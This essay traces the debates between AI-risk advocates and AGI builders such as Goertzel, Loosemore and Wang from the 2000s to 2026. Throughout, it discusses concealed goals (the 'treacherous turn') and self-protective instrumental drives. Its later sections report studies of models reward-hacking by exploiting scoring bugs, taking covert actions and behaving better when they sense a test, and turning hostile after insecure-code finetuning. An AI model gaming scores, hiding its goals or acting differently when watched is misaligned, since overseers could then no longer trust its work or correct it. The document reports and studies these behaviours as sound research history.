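A reader soon posted a version of the argument that does not mention random minds. In this version, a hard takeoff makes the AI extremely powerful, and its goals become fixed once it understands itself well enough to protect them. Any important human value missing at that point stays missing, and an AI has almost no chance of arriving at human values by itself. This argument is harder for Goertzel to dismiss because it applies to an AGI that people have tried to make friendly, but it still assumes a hard takeoff and fixed goals.

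In April, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) moved on to a paper by Nick Bostrom. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel thought this might be true but asked, "who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead: in the real world, some levels of intelligence are much more likely to go with some goals than with others. For example, he doubted that a superintelligence would keep the goal of calculating the digits of pi, because the job hardly needs superintelligence. A commenter answered that many humans happily devote themselves to pi, which has led them to invent new algorithms and build supercomputers.

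Bostrom's paper also discussed convergent instrumental goals, intermediate aims that help with a wide range of final goals, such as gathering resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. Goertzel accepted that such aims would be useful to many agents, but he did not think it followed that real AGIs would pursue them, unless something like natural selection favored those that did. Muehlhauser replied that planning is enough, because an intelligent system looking for ways to reach its goals will find these. He was right that the argument does not need natural selection, but it does need a machine that plans to achieve definite goals. Goertzel doubted that "optimizing" would be a useful description of a superintelligence, and compared it to a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power".

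Muehlhauser stopped there because he thought they were learning less and less from each other. In his closing remarks, Goertzel argued that both sides were relying mostly on intuition. The institute's people, he said, felt that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone but could defend only the claim that this was plausible. He felt that OpenCog would become a benevolent AGI if people raised it properly, but he too could defend only the claim that this was plausible.

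He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This fairly describes how most research works, but societies do not let people try everything on a hunch. A drug maker must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, because other people would bear the harm, and in the worst case an AGI would harm everyone.

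The dialogue changed at least one reader's mind, though probably not in the way Goertzel would have liked. This reader had thought of unfriendly AI as being like the Y2K bug, a danger so obvious that anyone competent enough to build an AGI would deal with it in time, but wrote that the interviews with AI researchers "have disabused me of that idea". Another reader objected that Goertzel had never said good behavior would come automatically.

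### Nine ways, a nanny and a reply to Bostrom

During the debate, Goertzel published two sets of proposals. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI. They looked for ways to make friendliness significantly more likely than not, and rejected the view that the only options were to throttle AGI development or to plunge "recklessly into the complete unknown". On his website, Goertzel recommends the article for its lengthy discussion of why open-source development would help AGIs to treat people well.

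As in his 2010 essay, Goertzel rejected proof as a requirement, but he now had a list of things to do instead. He moved a little closer to the risk advocates in practice by taking seriously the job of improving the odds. But "more likely than not" is a much lower standard than theirs, since a machine with a 60% chance of being friendly would meet it.

Goertzel's other proposal was the AI Nanny, which, like the Singularity Steward he had proposed in 2004, would hold back dangerous technology until humanity understood it better. In the paper that he and Muehlhauser discussed, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that the Nanny's builders would probably first have to solve the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself. Goertzel answered that the Nanny could be well above human level without being designed to rewrite itself. Muehlhauser thought an advanced AI would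 want to improve itself whatever its design, since that would help with almost any goal, but he agreed that the Nanny idea deserved several papers.

In proposing the Nanny, Goertzel accepted more of the risk argument than his rhetoric suggests, because there is little reason to build one unless unrestricted AGI might be very dangerous. The Nanny is also a risky remedy, since a machine able to police the whole world could do enormous harm if its goals were wrong. But Goertzel had already accepted this much in 2004, so the proposal was not a new concession to the institute.

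In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom as one of several well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. Goertzel (2015), in a paper with the same main title as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, criticized the book for arguing that governments should heavily regulate advanced AI and perhaps restrict it to a few approved researchers. He came to regard the book as a more formal version of what Yudkowsky had been writing for years.

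The paper also drew on "open-ended intelligence", a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. Goertzel later explained that in this theory an intelligent system does not essentially maximize anything. It has two partly conflicting drives, to preserve itself as a distinct system and to grow beyond what it has been. In 2012 he had used goal achievement as a working definition of intelligence and admitted that he had no clear alternative. By 2015 he had an alternative that moved him further from the risk advocates, most of whose arguments are about machines that pursue goals.

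### Goertzel in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Goertzel responded that October in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, saying that neither the book's arguments nor the crux of his reply was new. He thought Yudkowsky's main mistake was to treat intelligence as pure optimization, separate from the experience and relationships that shape real minds. He pointed out that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals.

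A commenter in the 2010 thread had already suggested an answer to this. Social animals may well need empathy, but that is no reason to expect it in a machine that engineers design, or to expect an evolved mind to feel it for creatures it never lived with. A reader of the 2025 post objected that Goertzel had overstated the book's claim. Goertzel wrote that the book treated beneficial AGI as impossible, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares were predicting what would happen if people built a superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

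In May 2026 Goertzel debated Liron Shapira, a podcast host who is much more pessimistic about AI. Shapira published the transcript as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, which makes it possible to compare Goertzel's views with those he held in 2010.

| Premise | Goertzel in 2010 | Goertzel in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A random mind would be unfriendly | Plausible, but not convincing | Probably true, but irrelevant, because nobody will build a random mind |
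| Human values are fragile | Doubtful | Training already influences language models, which hints that machines can learn values |
| A hard takeoff is likely | Possible, with unknown odds | AI will be significantly superhuman 6 to 12 months after reaching human level, or sooner |
| A powerful AGI without a proof of friendliness will be deadly | No strong view | A compassionate superintelligence with the right design will probably stay compassionate |

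The third row shows Goertzel's biggest move toward Yudkowsky. In the early 2000s, their disagreement about takeoff speed seemed like a possible crux. Goertzel now expects something close to a hard takeoff, around 2029, and still wants to build AGI. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, he said yes, partly because he thought his own group would finish first. So takeoff speed can't have been the only thing they disagreed about.

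The fourth row also shows a change. In 2004 Goertzel strongly suspected that no AI could radically improve itself and keep humane values. He now says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a superintelligence could do so if it starts out compassionate and has the right design. The argument works best for machines with enormous resources, which can simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not extend it to an AGI barely at human level. He also tried to show that an AGI with nasty values would eventually become kind, but could not convince himself.

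This admission is important because it means the first AGI's values matter a great deal, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had long argued. In the same conversation, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading" but granted that it is probably true in principle. He and Shapira agreed that the important question is which machines people will actually build. Goertzel thinks that giving an AGI good values is no harder than other major engineering projects, and he compared it to raising children. When Shapira asked how much of a child's compassion is inborn, Goertzel acknowledged that the capacity for compassion is inborn and that engineers would have to design it into an AGI.

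Goertzel's own experiments show some of the difficulties. His team's agent OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code while talking to a user. It sometimes misunderstands what the user wants, and it has occasionally disabled itself. The team now has it clone itself and test changes on the clone first, the precaution Goertzel described to Yudkowsky in January 2001. He regards such failures as a good reason to experiment while the systems are too weak to be dangerous. He said he would have preferred to solve the problem with theory, but that Yudkowsky's institute had also found its mathematics easier to apply to machines with nearly unlimited computing power than to practical ones.

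Goertzel has not become more willing to wait. He most fears the period just after the first human-level AGI, when rival governments might race each other to superintelligence, and he hopes that open, decentralized development will prevent such a race. Asked for his probability of doom, he answered "π percent", as a joke about how little anyone can know. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (September 2026), he called Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect" and attacked a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the leading AI companies slow down.

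Yudkowsky and several colleagues have since published the kind of single, ordered statement that Goertzel asked for in 2010. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. Its main points do not mention random minds or mathematical proof. Goertzel agrees with the first point and rejects the next two, so the dispute is now mostly about what an AGI will be like and how hard it is to give one good values.

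### Why they went on disagreeing

By 2012 each side could state the other's position fairly accurately, but one LessWrong reader thought they were still imagining different machines. People on the site tended to picture an AGI as a computer program, whereas Goertzel pictured something about half program and half person. Raising an AGI kindly will not correct a mistaken goal if it is a program that maximizes whatever its designers wrote down, but a proof about utility functions may have little to do with how a more childlike AGI turns out. Nobody had an AGI in 2012, so neither side could show which picture was right.

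The two sides also needed different amounts of evidence before they would act. Goertzel offered to stop if his work would "most probably" be destructive, which suggests a probability above 50%. If he and Muehlhauser had agreed on a 20% chance that OpenCog would kill everyone, Muehlhauser could have considered that an overwhelming reason to wait, while Goertzel could have kept working without breaking his word. Goertzel also believed the world without AGI was very dangerous, so he saw waiting as a risk too.

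Muehlhauser wanted to write the missing papers but had an institute to run. Goertzel enjoyed theory but thought building AGI was more important, and he spent much of his time on commercial projects to pay his mortgage and put his children through college. Michael Anissimov, a longtime institute staff member, had promised Goertzel a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea but had not delivered it by March 2012.

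Good will kept the conversation going, but it may also have made the disagreement easier to tolerate. Goertzel wrote that the confidence of Yudkowsky and Anissimov did not really bother him, because they were friendly to him and had "agreed to disagree". Abuse from strangers made him write the essay, which led to Muehlhauser's concession.

Goertzel had known Yudkowsky for a long time but did not have an accurate picture of how Yudkowsky's views had developed. In 2025 he recalled that Yudkowsky had visited Webmind in 2000, urged the company to consider stopping, and also shown him Flare, the programming language Yudkowsky was designing for an AGI. Goertzel called this a contradiction and said that Yudkowsky had "oscillated" ever since between wanting to build AGI and warning that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's own writings are more consistent with a single, gradual change between 2000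 and 2002.

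## Loosemore and Wang, two builders who were not persuaded, 2006–2015

Goertzel conceded some points to the risk advocates, though he never agreed to wait. Richard Loosemore and Pei Wang conceded much less. Both had their own ideas about how to build a mind, and both thought the advocates were worrying about a kind of machine that nobody would build. Loosemore's dispute with Yudkowsky became so bitter that Yudkowsky banned him from SL4. Wang and Luke Muehlhauser exchanged polite letters for two weeks in 2012.

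### The quarrel on SL4

Loosemore was arguing against the risk advocates a year before the ban. In an August 2005 post to SL4, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, he stressed that an AI would have desires but would also understand them, including what each part of its motivation system did. He was answering Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, who had argued that understanding a motive does not make a machine want to change it. Atkins asked where, in the software of an AI that only wanted to make paperclips, it would decide to override that goal, and answered, "It simply won't, because that isn't what it wants."

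That October, Loosemore dismissed the idea of proving how an AGI would behave. He compared it to proving that no tree could ever evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. Michael Wilson, another subscriber, replied that formally verifiable AGIs would be more like software than like living things.

The quarrel that led to the ban was about psychology. Yudkowsky had posted part of a chapter on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Many then say she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

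Loosemore objected in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006), a thread he started that May. He argued that in ordinary conversation people would probably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not an active feminist. He also thought the habits behind such answers might be part of powerful mechanisms that a mind could not work without.

Yudkowsky was still answering Loosemore on August 25. He wrote that experimenters had ruled out the conversational explanation many times, and that researchers already treated these errors as clues to useful mental shortcuts. Loosemore had named several psychologists he had discussed such questions with. Yudkowsky looked up two and found no papers by them in the field. Loosemore had also got a related puzzle wrong, and explained that he had been rushing and had noticed the proportions of the letters in it. Yudkowsky pointed out that this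 was the standard explanation of the error.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the literature, but this had little to do with whether Loosemore was right about AI. Loosemore proposed that an outside expert settle the dispute. Yudkowsky instead banned him from the list and told the other subscribers to stop discussing it. One subscriber later said Yudkowsky had been basically right but the ban was disproportionate. Another recalled that traffic on SL4 fell for months and many people moved to a new list started by Goertzel.

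The ban continued to affect how people treated Loosemore. In 2012 he complained on LessWrong that the institute's supporters brought up the ban whenever he discussed AGI, and he called the institute cult-like. Another reader asked why, if that were true, LessWrong users had so heavily upvoted a long critique of the institute by Holden Karnofsky. Yudkowsky later insulted Loosemore while warning readers not to waste time arguing with him, and Loosemore responded by mentioning his attorney.

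### A machine too incoherent to be dangerous

Loosemore developed his argument in a 2014 symposium paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, and in a 2015 essay on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. The drip came from the writer Gary Marcus, who had suggested that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous supply of dopamine. Loosemore thought no machine could be clever enough to do this and foolish enough to want to. His reasoning had five steps:

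1. A machine able to overpower humanity would have to understand the world extremely well.
2. It would therefore know that its own reasoning was fallible, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short.
3. It would have overwhelming evidence that the drip was such an error, since its makers would be telling it so.
4. If it went ahead, it would be acting as though its conclusions could not be wrong while knowing that they could.
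5. A machine that tolerated this contradiction would have tolerated others throughout its development, so it would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

Loosemore called the assumption in the fourth step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and accused the risk advocates of building it into their imaginary machines. He quoted Hibbard's 2006 reply to the smiley-face example as an earlier version of the same complaint.

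Loosemore also criticized what Yudkowsky had written about safeguards. Yudkowsky had agreed that an AI should check its plans with its programmers, but warned that it might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why the AI had not checked with them before the rewiring. The answer depends on how the designers write the safeguard. Loosemore was picturing a rule that the AI must get permission before every action, which would apply to the rewiring too. Yudkowsky's example used a goal of maximizing the programmers' satisfaction, which would not prevent the rewiring, for the same reason that Hibbard's happiness reward failed.

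### Many weak constraints

Loosemore thought the machines the advocates described went wrong because they had a few explicit goals and a utility function, so one badly written line could ruin everything. He proposed a design he called swarm relaxation, in which a very large number of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The machine's motives would work the same way as its thinking, and no single constraint would dominate.

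A simplified formula shows why this might be safer:

support for a plan = sum over all constraints of (weight × fit)

Fit is +1 if the plan agrees with a constraint and −1 if it conflicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has 1,000 constraints of equal weight, drawn from everything it knows about subjects such as happiness, consent, family and medicine. Ordinary help agrees with 900 of them and conflicts with 100, for a score of +800. The drip agrees with 50 and conflicts with 950, for a score of −900. If the programmers got 20 constraints exactly backward, neither score would change by more than 40. A machine with the single rule "maximize pleasure" has no other constraints to outweigh a mistake in that rule.

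Loosemore pointed out that about seven billion people already had minds of roughly this kind, while nobody had built a human-level mind of the logical kind. In a 2011 email, *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, he described an AGI with motives as stable as a person's but without selfishness or aggression. He thought a stray cosmic ray was about as likely to make such an AGI violent as to give someone a working third arm.

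The arithmetic works only if the errors are mostly independent. If the machine learned all its constraints from people's reactions, one misunderstanding about what those reactions mean could affect hundreds of constraints at once. A system that settles into the state that best satisfies its constraints is still maximizing something, even if nobody wrote down a utility function, and a sufficiently powerful search might find a strange plan that scores well. When LessWrong readers suggested psychological manipulation as an example, Loosemore answered that the machine's concept of manipulation would be linked to deception, and deception to harm, so it would recognize the plan as unfriendly. He admitted that nobody had built a complete AGI this way.

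In 2012 Loosemore and Goertzel published a chapter called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". Loosemore accepted that machines might improve very quickly, so takeoff speed does not explain his disagreement with the advocates. He thought the machines would be safe if people built them properly.

### Knowing what people want without wanting it

Rob Bensinger, who later co-wrote *The Problem*, answered Loosemore on LessWrong in 2013. He imagined someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfill their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The person reasons that the superintelligence must have been too stupid to understand, too weak to obey, or hateful, but finds none of these plausible. Bensinger replied, much as Bostrom had argued in 1998, that it could have understood perfectly and not cared, because its goals come from whatever its programmers originally wrote.

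Bensinger's other main point was that the programmers have to write the first version's goals before the machine is clever enough to help them. They could add an instruction to become friendly as soon as it understands friendliness, but they would have to code that instruction too, using their own imperfect idea of what it means. If they managed to make the machine care about their real intentions, he wrote, they would already have solved the problem.

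Loosemore said this misrepresented him as arguing that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous. He objected to imagining a machine that was wildly incoherent about human happiness but brilliant at everything else, including outwitting the people who tried to unplug it. He thought anyone who believed in such a machine had to show that it was possible.

But the fourth step of his argument has a gap. A commenter on his 2015 essay imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximize a quantity called B001, which they believe measures benevolence. The AI could know both that its makers wanted something else and that the drip would produce the most B001. Both beliefs would be true, so it would have no error to correct. In the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another commenter suggested that the scenarios assume "value infallibility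 or goal infallibility", and that such a machine could be quite humble about its reasoning. Loosemore told the first commenter that he was only repeating the standard line, which the essay had already dealt with. The essay does deal with a machine that aims to do what its makers meant and acts on its best guess at that, but it does not show that a machine built to maximize B001 would be incoherent.

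The fifth step is also doubtful. If a machine is wrong about electrical circuits, the circuits it designs will fail, which gives it a reason to correct the error. A difference between its goal and its makers' intentions does not make its plans fail in this way. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception, and this does not make them worse at engineering.

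Loosemore was right that some advocates had described the danger badly. In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise rules and has no common sense. A machine that understands English very well would not read English instructions that way. Bensinger's version avoids this mistake, but it assumes that programmers write the goals separately from what the machine learns, and that the goals then stay fixed. If designers could build the machine's motives out of concepts it had already learned, while it was still weak, the gap between knowing and caring might be much smaller. Without a machine to test, Bensinger expected this to be at least as hard as programming good values directly, while Loosemore expected it to come almost automatically with the right design.

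Loosemore held the same view a year or so later. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, he argued that people who had lost the argument about explicit goals always changed the scenario to one in which reinforcement learning controlled the AI. He thought reinforcement learning could never control a whole mind, and estimated that learning to cook a meal this way would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster. He wanted donors to stop paying for research into AIs controlled by reinforcement learning. He was too pessimistic about the method, which AI companies now use to train models that write software and carry out long tasks. But these models first learn from large amounts of text, so reward does not have to teach them everything, which partly supports his view that most of a mind's abilities come from other mechanisms.

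### Wang's case for educating an AGI

Muehlhauser wrote to Wang on April 7, 2012, the day before he began his dialogue with Hibbard. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang accepted the same list of shared statements, though his agreement depended on what "AGI" meant. To him, the term meant a system that works on roughly the same principles as the human mind. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, which is the normal condition for any real mind. By this definition, AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter and Legg studied, was not intelligent.

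Wang rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to speed up safety research and slow down work on capabilities. He thought it relied on a speculative idea of AGI that most researchers in the field did not share, and that restricting research because of imaginary risks could do as much harm as risky research. He also thought a friendly AI would result mainly from "proper education, not proper design". He wrote that nobody requires parents to guarantee that their babies will never become criminals, and that nobody could design an AGI with that guarantee either.

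His reason was that an adaptive system keeps deriving new goals from old ones, using beliefs that may be mistaken, and the new goals can override the old ones. For example, a household robot that starts with the goal of keeping its battery charged might learn to please the person who owns the charger. Years later it might still put pleasing that person first, even with chargers in every room. Its designers chose the first goal but could not fully control the experience that produced the second.

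Muehlhauser accepted that such intermediate goals would change, but he cited Bostrom's argument that an advanced agent would protect its final goals. He wrote that if a superintelligence's only final goal was to finish Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would do so, even without knowing how.

This was the main disagreement, but they hardly discussed it. When Muehlhauser first mentioned Bostrom's paper, Wang could not access it and guessed at its assumptions. Muehlhauser offered to email it, and on April 19 he quoted the key passage. Wang ended the dialogue the next day, saying that they had made their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of time.

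Bostrom's argument works for a machine that can tell its final goals from its other goals and can predict how learning will change them. Wang's machine might not be able to do either, since it never has enough knowledge or computing time. But this also makes Wang's position less reassuring. If nobody can control which goals an AGI ends up with, that is a reason to be careful about building one. One LessWrong reader pointed out that Wang had given a strong argument against funding safety research but none against cutting funds for capabilities research. The reader also doubted the comparison with children, because children have familiar drives and limited strength and still sometimes grow up to be awful people.

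Wang also argued that safety research could not get far without working systems. He expected researchers to learn how to educate an AGI mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", as parents learn with children. Muehlhauser replied that researchers could work on many problems before then, such as finding out what people want. He also asked whether Wang would apply his rule that more research brings more safety to work on making bird flu deadlier. Wang did not answer the question about flu, but said that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down.

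Muehlhauser and Wang both made concessions without changing their conclusions. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that it looked impossible "right now", but thought people had to attempt it anyway. Wang agreed that an AGI's initial goals matter, that education could not guarantee safety, and that the institute was free to promote its own research. Each of these points could have started a longer discussion. For example, they might have asked how much risk would justify waiting if neither design nor education could guarantee a safe AGI.

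### Later evidence on understanding and motivation

Language models have made it possible to test some of these claims. They learn from text what people mean, and developers then train them to behave well, so much of the understanding comes before the goals. Bensinger's scenario had the opposite order. Anthropic has had a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, then trained it on the results. This is a practical example of Loosemore's claim that designers could use what a machine understands to guide what it does.

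Understanding what users want has not been enough to make models do it, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models sometimes got high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of doing the task. The models could tell that users would not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. This supports Bensinger's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it. It also counts against Loosemore's claim that a machine with such a conflict could not become very capable, because these were among the most capable models available. The finding does not show that the models have the fixed, explicit goals Bensinger described.

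Training can narrow the gap. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert action before it acted, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The true improvement may be smaller, because the model sometimes realized it was being tested and this made it behave better. The result is encouraging for Loosemore's view that knowledge can guide motives, but it required deliberate training.

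Wang's emphasis on experience also looks better now than it may have in 2012. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. This did not happen when the examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something general from the examples, and what it learned depended on their context as well as their content. This fits Wang's view that experience shapes what a system pursues, but it also counts against education as a safeguard, since nobody had meant to teach the model hostility.

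Researchers needed working models for all three of these studies, as Wang had predicted. But Muehlhauser's side had described the difference between knowing and caring before any such models existed, so some useful safety work could come first. This evidence doesn't settle whether research should slow down, because that also depends on how dangerous the next system is and whether people can correct its mistakes.

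### What the tone explains

Loosemore had set out his main idea on SL4 a year before the ban, so the ban did not cause his disagreement, but it did make the disagreement harder to examine. In 2012 he and LessWrong readers spent much of a long thread arguing about who had been dishonest in 2006. Loosemore also dismissed some fair objections, including the one about B001, as rude or as repetitions of the standard line. Bensinger's reply to him was much clearer than anything in the SL4 quarrel, partly because Bensinger kept to the subject of AI.

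Muehlhauser and Wang were courteous, which helped them state their disagreement in a few pages and admit weaknesses without embarrassment. Their courtesy also made it easy for Wang to end the conversation just after Muehlhauser had presented his best argument, and Muehlhauser did not press him. Some readers came away with more respect for Wang than for the institute. One reader thought the institute would have to communicate better if it wanted builders' support, and another suggested talking to students, who would lose less by deciding that AI research was dangerous.

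Loosemore and Wang had both long been committed to a particular idea of how minds work. The advocates mostly argued about agents that maximize a utility function, which both men considered the wrong kind of machine. Hibbard, by contrast, had changed his mind after reading an objection that applied directly to the reward-driven machine he had proposed. Muehlhauser told Wang that his definition of AGI covered Wang's design, but never went through that design to show where it would become dangerous.

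## The argument reaches leading researchers and investors, 2014–2015

At the start of 2013, an AI researcher could still dismiss the risk argument in a blog post. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had argued in the New York Times that machines smarter than people might be dangerous enough to deserve study. Dechter (2013) replied in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried", and that his months of work on an AI algorithm had informed his pessimism about such machines. Two years later, Google's director of research and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund some of it. By the end of 2015, Musk had also helped start a laboratory to build AGI.

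### What *Superintelligence* added

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Most of its central arguments were already online or in Bostrom's papers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a review for donors, takes two illustrations from Bostrom: the Riemann hypothesis disaster, which Yudkowsky had discussed in 2001, and the paperclip maker, which Bostrom had used in 2003.

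The book organized and named these arguments. In 2003 Yudkowsky had warned on SL4 that a machine with a bad goal might appear to work until it was powerful enough to carry the goal out. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". He also divided safeguards into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals, and looked for ways each could fail.

Bostrom also restated the argument about takeoff speed so that people could see what they disagreed about:

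rate of improvement = effort spent improving the machine ÷ difficulty of improving it

If the difficulty of improving the machine stays the same, it improves at a steady pace while people supply the effort. Once the machine supplies most of the effort, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, and growth becomes exponential. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to the machine's ability, the two cancel out and growth is steady again. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued for weeks in 2008 about roughly this question. The formula did not settle it, because nobody could measure the difficulty in advance.

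Yudkowsky adopted some of the new vocabulary. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses Bostrom's name for the task of building a superintelligence that wants good outcomes. It also improves Yudkowsky's old smiley-face example. In the new version, the AI first makes real people smile, so its designers think their method works. It makes the tiny molecular faces only after it becomes much more capable.

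The book came closer than any earlier work to the single, ordered argument that Goertzel had asked for in 2010, but it did not persuade him. It was also more cautious than the "Scary Idea", and Bostrom wrote in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes.

The credentials of *Superintelligence* mattered too. The Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of Stuart Russell's later *Human Compatible* describes that book as valuable partly because it proves that top scientists take AI safety seriously, a role it says *Superintelligence* used to fill. In November 2014, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* suggested that *Superintelligence* had heavily influenced recent warnings by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Musk had recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But both men had spoken up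 before the book went on sale. Hawking had published a warning with Russell and two physicists that spring, and CNBC ran a story about both men's fears on June 21. The book probably didn't start their concern, but it probably strengthened it and gave them something to recommend.

According to an excerpt on Slashdot, Edward Moore Geist of Stanford thought Bostrom's book offered an unworkable solution to a problem that probably didn't exist, but he agreed that it was time to take AI's ethical and policy implications seriously. A commentary carried by the broadcaster GBH objected to giving machines human values at all. It argued that if machines cannot have values, people are just talking about safe appliances, and if machines can have values, they are persons, and imposing values on them is a kind of slavery. This argument overlooks machines that pursue goals without being persons, which were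 the ones Bostrom mostly had in mind. But it would be a serious objection to some of his remedies if the machines turned out to be conscious.

### Stuart Russell's reasons

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig of Google. He is the clearest case of a leading AI researcher who became a risk advocate in this period, but he had been thinking about the subject for twenty years. In a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he recalled that the textbook's 1994 first edition had a section called "What if we do succeed?", which he wrote because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about the question. He also ran a workshop in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture", and came away believing that most of his colleagues weren't interested in the long-term effects of their work.

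By early 2014 Russell thought they could no longer put the question off. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarizes his reasons. Progress had sped up in many parts of AI, and a company could earn billions of dollars by slightly improving an algorithm, so the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier.

Russell also described the problem of specifying goals much as the risk advocates did. He said nobody knew how to write a utility function that would never lead a machine to an unacceptable decision. Training the machine with rewards would not avoid the problem, because somebody would still have to define when it gets the reward. He thought Bostrom's paperclip argument applied to both methods. He said this about four months before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book cannot have changed his mind, though Bostrom's earlier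 work may have helped.

Russell gave more credit to particular arguments that November, when he replied to skeptics on Edge, a website where scientists debate large questions. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a news item from the Cambridge center he advised, he wrote that many unconvincing arguments about AI had been refuted but more substantial ones remained. He named Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued at the builders' 2008 conference that machines with almost any goal would try to gather resources and protect themselves. In another Edge essay, he credited Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining how misaligned values and growing ability together could lead to "perhaps even species-ending problems".

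He wanted only a convincing argument, not proof, for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster. Goertzel had said in 2012 that he would stop his work if someone showed that it would most probably be destructive. Because their thresholds differed, the two men could have assigned the same probability to a catastrophe and still disagreed about whether to act.

Progress in AI seems to have made the problem urgent for Russell, while the arguments changed his idea of what the problem was. He told Quanta Magazine that people had gradually refined their arguments over the last few years, and that the argument about value alignment was the most convincing. He was also impressed by a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. If a newborn baby did that, he said, "you would think it was possessed". The program failed at games that required planning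 many steps ahead, and he was not saying that AGI was close. But he thought that if researchers solved two or three such problems, there might be no major obstacle left to human-level AI.

Russell has also told a more personal story, including to the journalist de Quetteville. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he was riding the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, listening to a Samuel Barber choral piece he was about to rehearse, when he realized that AI should support experiences like this one. The realization affected his plan more than his view of the danger. He came to think that designers should make a machine learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective.

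One method, inverse reinforcement learning, has the machine watch a person's behavior and work out what score the person seems to be trying to raise, rather than look for behavior that raises a given score. Russell's example was a household robot that sees its owner get out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine and then look happy, and infers that people value coffee in the morning. The method resembles the value learner Daniel Dewey had proposed in 2011 and has a similar weakness, because the designers must decide how behavior reflects values. A robot that watched a smoker might conclude that people value lung disease. Russell conceded that a machine would miss some human values, but hoped to prove that one that got the basics right could not do much harm.

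There is no sign that Russell ever denied the danger, so he is not an example of a skeptic who lost an argument. But he came to see it as more urgent, and in 2014 he began using his standing among AI researchers, which Yudkowsky lacked, to draw attention to it.

### Brooks, Ng and LeCun

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, published an essay in November 2014 arguing that AI was a tool and not a threat. He thought it was a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years. In his view, people had seen real advances in one part of AI and wrongly concluded that researchers were close to building a machine with a mind and will of its own.

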